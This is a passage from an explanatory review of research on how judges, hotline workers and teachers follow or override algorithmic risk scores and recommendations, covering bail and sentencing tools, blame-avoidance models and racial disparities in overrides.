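The judges' leniency toward young defendants doesn't seem to come from seeing in the recorded facts that some were less dangerous than their scores implied. The researchers tested this by adding their own risk prediction to the comparison. The appendix reports that young defendants still received sentences about 23% shorter than those of similar older defendants, almost exactly the same gap as before. However, judges could have learned something in court that the records lacked.

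Courts have long treated young people as less blameworthy because they are more impulsive and still developing. A judge who shares that view can agree that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison is the wrong sentence. Youth is also one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so this leniency limits how much crime using a risk score can prevent.

Adopting the tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, and lengthened their sentences by about 12%. Judges' discretion prevented a larger increase. In the 2019 draft's simulation of judges following every recommendation, the relative rise in incarceration was 15 points. The draft gives the simulated relative rise in sentence length as 53% in one place and 45% in another.

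The 2024 version puts more weight on one benefit of full compliance, that fewer people would have gone to jail or prison. The size of that benefit depends on what counts as compliance, and the appendix uses four definitions.

| Simulated rule | Incarceration, all eligible defendants | Incarceration, under-23s relative to older defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All low-risk defendants avoid jail and prison | −19 points | +12 points |
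| Low-risk defendants facing jail avoid it, and those facing prison get 12 months in jail | −7 points | +8 points |
| As in the row above, but high-risk defendants get the average sentence for their score and guidelines | +5 points | +11 points |
| As in the row above, but low-risk defendants facing prison also avoid incarceration | −7 points | +16 points |

The last column compares young defendants with older ones, so a positive number doesn't always mean that more young people would be locked up. Under the first rule, incarceration would fall by 19 points overall. About 27% of eligible defendants were under 23, which implies a fall of roughly 10 points for younger defendants and 23 for older ones. Under the third rule, incarceration would rise for both groups.

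Judges also seemed to use the tool less over time. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% later. The tool may have lost its novelty, or judges may have decided that it added little to what they already knew. One Virginia judge, asked about risk assessment, compared it to going to psychics.

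### A low score as protection from blame

The effect of Virginia's other risk tool, for sex offenders, is hard to explain by its predictions alone. A high enough score raised the maximum sentence under the guidelines by 50%, 100% or 300%, and no score led the tool to recommend a shorter sentence. Yet according to the 2019 draft, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated after the tool's introduction, and their sentences became about 24% shorter.

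The researchers call one possible explanation the "Willie Horton" hypothesis, after an offender who featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. Judges may lose their jobs if they are lenient with someone who then commits a terrible crime, but they rarely hear about it when they lock up someone harmless. If a lenient decision goes wrong, the judge can cite a low score to defend it. Several judges told the researchers that this mattered to them.

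The evidence for an explanation based on blame is suggestive at best. The tool gave judges only a ranking of offenders, not a probability of reoffending, so they probably didn't learn from it that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. But nobody measured how much blame the judges expected. A separate article, *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023), reports that sentences fell for rape but rose for sexual assault, and an explanation based on blame would have to account for that difference.

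### Kentucky's short-lived bail reform

Kentucky is a better test because judges there already had risk predictions before the state added recommendations. The state's tool scored defendants from 0 to 24 on their risk of missing court or being arrested again. An official could tell the judge over the phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high, and the judge set bail within a few minutes.

A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk (a score below 14). Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

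Following the recommendation required a large change in practice. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before the reform judges had released only 32% without money bail. To match existing practice, the law would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4. Setting the cutoff at 14 rather than 4 was a policy decision that did not change the predictions.

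At first the reform seemed to work. The Intercept (2020) cites a study by Stevenson that found the rate of release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points. But by the start of 2016, more than half of this increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

The reform had a smaller effect on how many people left jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief, report that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, when full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. This 4-point rise was smaller than the 13-point rise in release without money bail, probably in part because some of the people released without money bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the reform.

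Judges varied widely in how often they followed the recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Some followed it for more than 70% of these defendants, while others almost never did. The median judge followed it for 37%.

### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

Stevenson's study measured the effect of the whole reform. Albright tried to isolate the recommendation's effect by testing two theories about why it might matter. If a recommendation only gives judges information about risk, it should have had no effect in Kentucky, because judges could already learn the risk level. If it also protects them from blame, they should have become more lenient towards the defendants it covered.

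In Albright's model, judges care only about their reputation. Nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well, so detention does the same damage to the judge's reputation either way. If money bail always led to detention, the judge would detain when p > Cd/Cm, where p is the chance of misconduct if the defendant is released, Cd is the damage from detention, and Cm is the blame for a bad release. If Cd is 1 and Cm is 3, the threshold is 33%, and halving Cm raises it to 67%. The threshold moves in the same direction as in the earlier formula, but by more.

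Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when the method for calculating scores didn't change. Under the same law, police had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences. She compared low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who received the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who didn't. Lenient bail decisions rose by about 50% for the first group relative to the second. For defendants near the cutoff of 14, the rise was about 40%.

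Some of this could have come from judges who had ignored the risk level until the law required them to consider it. To estimate how often judges had done this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk. The label changes there, but after the reform the recommendation was the same on both sides, so any sudden jump in bail decisions at that boundary shows that judges were responding to the label. Dividing the jump before the reform by the jump after it gives an estimate of how often judges were already using the label. Albright's estimate was about 80% of cases.

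After allowing for this, Albright concludes that the recommendation alone increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff. These increases are relative, so if judges had given lenient bail to 20 of every 100 such defendants before, they would now give it to 26 to 28.

Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanors who had no earlier convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors, even though a judge hardly needs a tool to see that such people are low-risk.

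This is good evidence that the recommendation did more than convey a prediction. The evidence that it worked by reducing blame is weaker. The recommendation was written into state law, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they should, which would produce the same rise in lenient bail.

The comparison also assumes that the reform didn't make judges harsher towards high-risk defendants. In Virginia, judges seem to have treated a missing recommendation as a reason to be severe. If Kentucky's judges did the same, part of the measured gap would come from that harshness, and the estimate would be too large.

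The reform's effect faded, though it should have lasted if the recommendation had permanently reduced the blame for bad releases. Judges may have found that following the law protected them less than they had hoped, or training and publicity may have partly caused the early change. Albright's data end two years after the reform and aren't enough to tell.

### Who bears the blame

If fear of blame affects judges, their response to a tool should depend on who can remove them. Kentucky's trial judges have to win elections to keep their jobs, and Virginia's need the state legislature to reappoint them. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) cite research showing that judges tend to give harsher sentences as an election approaches.

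They contrast these states with New Jersey, where the jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. The state's governor appoints judges, and the governors at the time supported the reform. But New Jersey also changed much else about its bail system at the same time, so we can't attribute the difference in outcomes to how it appoints judges. Pretrial detention doesn't always fall after a place adopts a risk tool. An opinion article in The Hill notes that it rose in Lucas County, Ohio.

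Officials with less independence may follow recommendations much more closely. Hausman (2024) found in *Risk Assessment as Policy* that officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) almost never overrode a recommendation to detain someone, while Virginia's judges overrode 57% of recommendations to divert and 27% of recommendations against diversion. Albright reports that when ICE stopped its tool from recommending release, the release rate fell by half, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time. An agency can therefore change policy substantially by adjusting software, with little public debate.

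### When rejecting a recommendation has a cost

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) offers a more general model, in which a recommendation is a default and rejecting it carries a penalty. The penalty may be institutional, for example if a supervisor audits overrides, or psychological, because people tend to feel worse about a mistake if they went against advice.

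In the notation used above, suppose that a bad release costs the judge an extra amount D if the algorithm recommended detention. The threshold for detaining becomes

Cd/(Cd + Cm + D).

If the algorithm recommended release, the extra cost applies to needless detention instead, and the threshold becomes

(Cd + D)/(Cd + D + Cm).

With Cd = 1, Cm = 3 and D = 1, a recommendation to detain lowers the threshold from 25% to 20%, and a recommendation to release raises it to 40%. The recommendation can therefore change the decision even if it gives the judge no new information.

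This can waste the judge's private information. Suppose the true social costs are 1 and 3, and the algorithm gives each of 100 defendants a risk of 30%. It recommends detaining them all, because 30% is above the 25% threshold. But the judge has heard from the defence lawyers and can tell that half of them have a risk of 20% and half 40%.

| Decision | Harmless people detained | Offenders released | Total cost |
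|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Detain everyone | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Release only those at 20% | 30 | 10 | 60 |

A judge who faces no extra cost for overriding the algorithm would choose the last row. If D is 3, the threshold falls to 14%, so the judge detains everyone and the total cost rises from 60 to 70. The prediction is accurate and the recommendation is better than releasing everyone, but the judge would do better without the recommendation.

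McLaughlin and Spiess therefore propose that an algorithm should withhold its recommendation unless following it is very likely to be better than what the person would have decided alone. In the example, it would give no recommendation for defendants at 30%. It could still recommend detention for a group at 60% if the judge's information could only move individuals to 50% or 70%, because both are above the threshold.

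Using this rule in a real court would require good estimates of how judges decide without help and of which defendants they would judge correctly. Judges would also have to treat the absence of a recommendation as neutral. In Virginia they apparently didn't, since defendants without a recommendation to divert received harsher sentences.

### Scores that make people focus on risk

Showing people only a score, without a recommendation, can still change their priorities. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes an online experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about whether to release defendants before trial or give people government loans for home improvements. The researchers measured both how risky participants thought each person was and how strongly that risk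 affected their decisions.

Seeing a risk assessment made participants' predictions more accurate, but it also changed how they used those predictions to make decisions. In the bail task, their decisions became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk. In the loan task, they became more cautious overall, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. These changes worked against the benefits of more accurate predictions.

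The threshold formula shows how this can happen. Suppose someone thinks a defendant has a 35% risk and sets their threshold at 40%, so they would release the defendant. A score then correctly lowers their estimate to 30%. But seeing a number for risk also makes them worry more about crime, and their threshold drops to 25%. They now detain the defendant, even though they consider the defendant less dangerous than before.

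The participants weren't judges, and nobody's freedom or money depended on their choices. Judges have much more practice at balancing risk against other aims, so they may be harder to influence. But the experiment shows that researchers can't assume a more accurate prediction will lead to a decision that better serves people's original aims.

### A tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

Pennsylvania's sentencing tool had little chance to influence judges in any of these ways. The state legislature ordered a risk tool in 2010, but years of criticism led the sentencing commission to remove its most controversial parts. The version that courts received in July 2020 calculates a risk score but doesn't show it to judges. If the tool rates a defendant as low or high risk, the judge sees only the words "Additional Information", a suggestion to order a background report before sentencing.

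For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, as well as probation officers and commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but those who did were probably more interested in such tools than most. In its own analysis, the commission also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

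Many judges called the tool useless. They already had habits about when to order a report, and nearly half said the reports contained little they couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. Others didn't know where to find the recommendation. One called a supervising judge during the interview because they didn't believe their county used such a tool. A report could also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks for the sake of a computer program.

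Some judges objected to risk tools in general, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But most supported using data in sentencing, and several liked other risk tools. Pruss therefore argues that distrust of algorithms doesn't explain the result, and puts more weight on local habits, poor training and the compromises that shaped the tool.

The threshold model supports this view. A label that covers both low-risk and high-risk defendants gives the judge little information about p. It also offers no protection from blame, because a judge can't defend a lenient sentence by pointing to a label that high-risk defendants receive too. A judge who follows the label therefore gains little and faces a delay.

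### Mistake or legitimate aim?

Suppose a tool correctly gives a 20-year-old a 30% risk of reoffending, and the judge chooses probation. The judge may have wrongly estimated the risk at 20%. They may have accepted the 30% but thought prison would do unusual harm to someone so young. Or they may have accepted it and felt a recommendation to divert the defendant from prison would protect the judge from blame if anything went wrong. Only the first is a mistake about risk, but we can't tell from the decision alone which explanation is right.

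Whether an aim is legitimate depends partly on the law. At sentencing, judges may consider how blameworthy someone is, so it would be wrong to count every lenient sentence for a high-risk young person as an error. Still, some of those people will commit crimes that prison would have prevented. A fair evaluation would estimate the harm from those crimes and let the public decide whether to accept it for the sake of leniency.

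Bail is different because the law usually limits judges to considering the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime. Stevenson and Doleac argue that reluctance to jail young people probably affects bail decisions anyway, so simulations such as the one by Kleinberg and colleagues may overstate how badly judges predict. The simulated gains may therefore be too large, but a judge who releases young people for reasons that bail law doesn't allow is still departing from the law, even if they predict perfectly. Rambachan assumed less about judges' aims and still found systematic mistakes in their predictions.

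Checking whether a judge's decisions are consistent can help distinguish some mistakes from aims. If a judge is lenient to young people because of their age, the young defendants they detain should still be riskier, on average, than similar young defendants they release. If the judge releases young defendants with a 40% risk and detains others with a 20% risk, and the cases don't differ in any other way the judge could care about, no risk threshold can explain this. The judge must be misjudging the risk or deciding erratically. This test needs good risk estimates for people in jail, which selective labels make hard to get. It also can't show that a consistent aim is acceptable, since a judge could be consistently harsher to one racial group.

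Fear of blame is harder to classify. Protecting one's career isn't a valid reason to jail someone, but many states elect judges to make them accountable to voters. A recommendation that reduces this fear could improve decisions if judges had been too cautious, or make them worse if judges' caution had matched the real harm of crime. Suppose a bad release is really 1.5 times as harmful as a needless detention, but fear of voters makes the judge act as if it were 3 times as harmful. A recommendation that halves the ratio the judge acts on then moves the threshold from 25% to the correct 40%. If the true ratio is 3, the same recommendation moves the threshold from the correct 25% to 40%.

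The recommendation also includes a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Detaining everyone above a risk of t implies that a bad release is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless detention. This ratio is 1.5 for a threshold of 40% and 9 for a threshold of 10%. A judge who overrides the rule may accept the prediction but disagree with the ratio. In Kentucky, elected legislators had chosen the cutoff, which gives judges a reason to respect it. But the risk levels came without probabilities, so judges couldn't work out what ratio the legislators had in mind.

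Courts could learn more by asking judges to record their own estimate of the risk, and then their reason for any override. Suppose the score puts the risk at 30%. A judge who writes "30%, but too young for prison" accepts the prediction but has a different aim. A judge who instead writes "10%" disagrees with the prediction, and later outcomes can help show who was right. Judges may not always admit to fearing blame, but courts would still learn more from honest answers about risk and age than they did in Virginia, where judges could reject a recommendation to divert without giving a reason.

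## Whether overrides correct errors, and who is affected

If courts recorded a reason for every override, they would learn why judges reject recommendations, but not whether doing so improves decisions. To override well, a judge usually needs predictive information that the algorithm lacks, and the skill to distinguish it from information that doesn't predict the outcome.

Suppose an algorithm estimates that each of 100 defendants has a 20% risk of offending if released, and recommends releasing them all. The judge also knows which defendants have threatened a witness and which have no telephone, information that the algorithm doesn't have. Of the ten who have threatened a witness, 6 would offend if released. Of another ten who have no telephone, 2 would offend, the same rate as in the whole group.

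| Whom the judge detains | Detained people who would have offended | Detained people who were harmless | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those who made threats | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Those who made threats and those without a telephone | 8 | 12 | −4 |

The second judge knows the same useful fact as the first, but loses its benefit by also acting on a useless one. Overrides raise accuracy only when more than half of them are right, and only 8 of the second judge's 20 are right.

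### Sixty-two bail judges and one algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that 90% of bail judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Their 2023 working paper describes the study in detail.

This mid-Atlantic city was one of the first places in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool. Like the PSA, its tool converts points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention whenever the new-arrest score is 6, which happens in about 16% of cases. Judges see the scores in a report that also contains facts the tool doesn't use, such as the defendant's race and address, details of the charges, and an official's notes on any special danger.

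Judges there generally decide from this report before the hearing starts. The defendant appears by video from jail, the judge rarely asks a question, and the hearing usually takes less than five minutes. The report therefore contains most of what a judge knows, which makes the city convenient for research. By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, outcomes the researchers call misconduct.

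The 62 judges handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The study counts defendants as detained if they stayed in jail because they didn't pay bail. Some of the harsh overrides may therefore be unintentional, because the judge expected the defendant to pay and go home.

A judge might override the algorithm because they disagree with it about who is dangerous, or because they want to jail more or fewer people overall. To isolate the first reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the comparison was a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who wants a different release rate but agrees with the algorithm's ranking would release the same people as this rule, so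 the misconduct rate would be the same. If the misconduct rate was higher among the people a judge released, the judge must have ranked defendants less accurately than the algorithm.

The rule would release some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They relied on the fact that defendants arrested at the same time were assigned to judges almost at random. For each score cutoff, they took the defendants at or below it and plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of these defendants the judge released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would be if all these defendants were released.

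The result depends heavily on this step. When the researchers instead made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about jailed defendants, they found that anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could have done worse than the algorithm. But the line doesn't have to extend far, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. In a more cautious version that extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

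On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm's ranking. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. That estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points and a range of roughly 42% to 97%.

Angelova and colleagues add that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to about 14.7%. But more defendants would commit misconduct in total. The judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13 in every 100 defendants committed misconduct, and releasing everyone would raise that to about 15.

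Different priorities don't seem to explain the result. It was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. But the study doesn't compare judges who have the algorithm with judges who don't, so the scores may still have helped the judges who saw them.

### What the better judges did differently

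The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify reliably which ones beat the algorithm, so the researchers compared two groups. They called a judge "high-skill" if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some judges in this group may therefore not beat it. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, so the differences weren't just luck.

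The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. They didn't have significantly more experience or significantly different political affiliations, and they were no more likely to have a law degree. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only 62 judges.

Both groups of judges also used the facts the algorithm relied on in nearly the same way. To see whether private information explained the gap between the groups, Angelova and colleagues trained a separate model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the better judges gained from information the algorithm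 lacked, and that the weaker judges would have improved by ignoring it.

Details in the reports may partly explain the weaker judges' errors. These judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, though neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people whose reports contained an official's warning, though both predicted misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones put more weight on race, while the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

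As conditions of release, the weaker judges also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim. This complicates the conclusion about skill, because if supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have better results without being better at predicting who is dangerous.

Weaker judges also seem to react more to crimes unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Occasionally a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Over the next four shifts, judges' release rates were 5.4 percentage points lower on average, before returning to normal, even though a different judge had usually released that person and the case provides almost no information about the next defendants. Most of the additional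 people detained were ones the algorithm recommended releasing. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants.

Release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points among weaker judges and rose by 0.2 points among better ones. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is only borderline significant. Misconduct among released defendants hardly changed after these cases, as one would expect if the judges had picked the additional people to jail more or less at random, but this estimate is also imprecise.

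### Hotline workers with a faulty score

Workers at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used private information more successfully. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault gave these workers wrong scores. Researchers could not ethically cause such a fault on purpose, because a wrong score might leave a child in danger.

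The workers decide which calls the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that estimates each child's chance of entering foster care and of being reported again. The tool shows the highest score for any child in the family, on a scale from 1 to 20. If a child's foster care score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

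The tool uses county records of the family's contact with child protection, the courts, public benefits and other services. Because of the fault, live searches of these records sometimes returned zeros, so the tool could score a parent with three earlier reports as if they had none. The county later recalculated the scores with the right data, which let the researchers compare the score on the worker's screen with the correct one. Most pairs of scores were the same or close, but some were far enough apart to change whether the worker needed a supervisor's approval.

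The workers had heard the call and could look up the correct facts in the county's records. Because of the fault, they had accurate information about part of the family's history that the algorithm did not use.

Workers were best at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15 and the correct score was higher, they sent almost 60% of calls for investigation, compared with about 30% of other calls with the same displayed scores. They also resisted some scores that were too high. At the highest displayed scores, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all calls with this requirement, but 57% of those where it was shown by mistake. At lower scores, there was no clear sign that workers noticed when a score was too high.

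The workers seem to have paid some attention to the tool. Among families whose correct score would trigger the approval rule, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. But the workers investigated these families at about the same rate even when the displayed score was far too low, which makes it harder to be sure that the tool caused the rise.

De-Arteaga and colleagues define an error as a difference from the score the tool should have displayed, and that score could itself be a bad prediction. They have some evidence that the workers' choices were sensible. Where the displayed score was from 11 to 15 but should have been higher, investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited, compared with 15% of other families with the same displayed scores. These figures leave out families whom nobody investigated, so they can't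 show how many children in danger the workers missed.

A missing history is also an unusually easy error to catch, because a worker can see a long record next to a low score. The worker gets no such clue when the data are correct but the model predicts badly. The bail judges were overriding an algorithm that worked as intended, so fewer of its recommendations needed correcting.

### How one score can produce unequal treatment

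Overrides can treat groups unequally even if the algorithm treats them the same. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants from group A and 100 from group B, and the two groups have identical scores. In each group, the algorithm recommends releasing 80 people and detaining 20.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to release that the judge overrides | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
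| Recommendations to detain that the judge overrides | 10 of 20 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| All overrides | 18 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| People detained | 18 | 34 |

The algorithm alone would have detained 20 people from each group. With the judge's overrides, group B's detention rate is nearly twice group A's. An audit of the scores would find no difference between the groups. An audit of the total override rate would find none either, because it counts lenient and harsh overrides together, and most overrides are lenient in group A and harsh in group B.

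The gap might be justified if the judge had good evidence that group B's defendants were riskier than their scores implied. But if the judge's extra information didn't predict misconduct, 16 more people from group B would be in jail for no benefit. Judges can also have other aims when they override scores unequally, as in Virginia, where they were more lenient to young defendants than to older ones with the same score.

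A gap can appear even if every judge treats both groups alike. Suppose one county's judge follows 80% of recommendations to release and another's follows 40%. If three quarters of group A live in the first county and three quarters of group B live in the second, the judges will follow 70% of release recommendations for group A and 50% for group B.

Kentucky's bail reform may have had both problems. In an earlier version of the study described above, Albright reported that recommendations to release widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical scores received lenient bail. De-Arteaga and colleagues, citing a 2019 draft, explain that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and that judges overrode them more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The abstract of Albright's 2025 version no longer mentions the racial gap, so this is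 safer to treat as an example of how a gap can arise than as a settled finding about Kentucky.

### How race and poverty change the effect of a score

In experiments, researchers can vary only the score and one fact about the person, or compare how much the same tool changes people's predictions about different groups. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, took the second approach. They asked 1,156 members of the public to estimate the risk that released defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Each participant read descriptions of 40 real defendants. The descriptions included race, which the tool did not use.

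The researchers measured the tool's influence on the same scale as the anchoring weight in the pathology experiment, from 0 for ignoring the tool to 1 for copying it. Their starting point was the average estimate from participants who hadn't seen the tool. When the tool's estimate was higher than that average, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. For example, if participants would estimate a defendant's risk at 30% on their own and the tool estimated 50%, they would raise their estimate to 40% for a Black defendant but only to about 32% for a white one. When the tool's estimate was lower, it tended to have more influence for white defendants, but those differences were smaller and mostly not significant.

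The gap in influence shrank from 0.38 to 0.07 when participants had to make their own estimate before seeing the tool's. Part of this drop could come from how the researchers measured influence, because in this condition they compared each final estimate with the same person's first one rather than with an average from other people. But the gap also shrank on a simpler measure, the difference between participants' final estimates and the tool's. Relative to the tool, participants overestimated Black defendants' risk by 2.3 percentage points more than white defendants' when they saw the tool's estimate straight away, and by 0.6 points more when they answered first. Answering first didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound trial, so it may not work for every task.

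Green and Chen also told some randomly chosen participants what each defendant had done. This feedback increased the racial gap to 4.1 points and made predictions less accurate. After seeing the first outcome, many participants started giving estimates of 0% or 100%. Feedback on one case at a time can mislead people about probabilities because each outcome is either yes or no.

The participants weren't judges and had no responsibility for a real defendant. But Green and Chen cite an analysis of actual court decisions in Broward County, Florida, which found that judges punished Black defendants more than white ones for crossing into a higher risk category.

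Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* describes an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan with 340 judges. Each judge read about a man convicted of a drug offence and chose probation, jail or prison. Some versions described him as a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school, and others as a computer technician with a degree. Half of the versions included the same risk assessment. The table gives the probability that a judge chose jail or prison.

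| Defendant | Without risk assessment | With risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Better-off | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The risk assessment raised the poorer man's chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points and lowered the better-off man's by the same amount. With equal numbers of poorer and better-off men, the overall incarceration rate would stay at about 53%. A court that looked only at the number of people jailed would conclude that the tool had no effect.

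Skeem and colleagues think a risk assessment may shift judges' attention from blame to future crime. A judge who is thinking about blame may see poverty as a partial excuse, but one who is thinking about future crime may see it as a sign of danger. This explanation is plausible, though the experiment didn't measure what the judges were thinking. The researchers also deliberately chose a case in which either probation or jail was a reasonable sentence, and the judges had little other information. The researchers expect the effect to be weaker in a real courtroom.

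### Caseworkers who made a smaller racial gap than the tool would have

Overrides can also make outcomes more equal. Cheng and colleagues found this at the Allegheny County hotline by comparing the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis with corrected data from the county. The table shows the share of children the county investigated and the share it would have investigated if the tool had decided alone.

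| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap in the workers' decisions was much smaller than the tool alone would have produced, but about the same as before they had the tool. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) also found that introducing the tool didn't affect disparities. So the workers kept the tool from widening the gap, but didn't use it to reduce existing disparities.

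In the simulation, the county investigates every child the tool labels high-risk, about 59% of Black and white children combined, while the workers investigated about 47%. This difference makes the comparison less direct than the one between the bail judges and their algorithm, which kept the release rate the same. But a stricter cutoff wouldn't obviously remove the tool's larger racial gap. If the county investigated only children in the tool's highest category, about 27% of the total, it would investigate 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points that is still larger than the workers'.

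It is unclear whether the workers' decisions were also more accurate. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%, but with the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues therefore no longer conclude that either was more accurate. They add that the workers weren't trying to predict the outcomes the tool predicts, and that an investigation can itself affect whether a child enters foster care.

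It is hard to say which gap was fairer without knowing how much danger the children were in. A high score might overstate the danger to a Black child, or a worker who overrides it might leave the child without help.

In the Colorado trial, by contrast, the score narrowed a gap in the workers' decisions. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers may rely on stereotypes when they have nothing to compare a family with, and that a low score prompted them to treat a Black child like other low-scoring children. A county can't know in advance whether workers will reduce disparities in the tool's scores or the scores will reduce disparities in the workers' decisions.

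### Errors that people leave in place

Overseers may also correct errors in one direction more readily than in the other. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a checklist showing which were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had, but the researchers had chosen it themselves, and it was always wrong. It was too low for students with four correct answers, who deserved 8, and too high for students with one, who deserved 2.

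The table gives the average distance between the teacher's own mark and the correct one.

| Mark the teacher reviewed | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought they were supervising an AI, so a student whose work deserved 8 would lose slightly more. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate it at 0.30 points, which they report as 22%.

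There was no significant difference for lenient marks. That estimate is imprecise, but a separate test found that the AI label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient. Whatever the label, the teachers were better at correcting marks that were too low than marks that were too high.

Goulas and colleagues argue that a harsh AI seems more competent, which makes teachers reluctant to contradict it. But they report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's for both kinds of error, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings only after choosing a mark, so they may have adjusted the ratings to fit the mark.

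Many teachers stayed close to the wrong mark even though the checklist made the right answer easy to work out. Real marking is more ambiguous, and the researchers point out that this could make teachers either defer more or rely more on their own judgement.

Judges in Maryland showed a similar tendency when people miscalculated recommended sentences. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but to accept mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Because people made these errors, we can't tell from this research whether an AI label would have made the judges less willing to correct harsh errors, as it did with the teachers.

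### Why a judge can beat an algorithm in one court and lose in another

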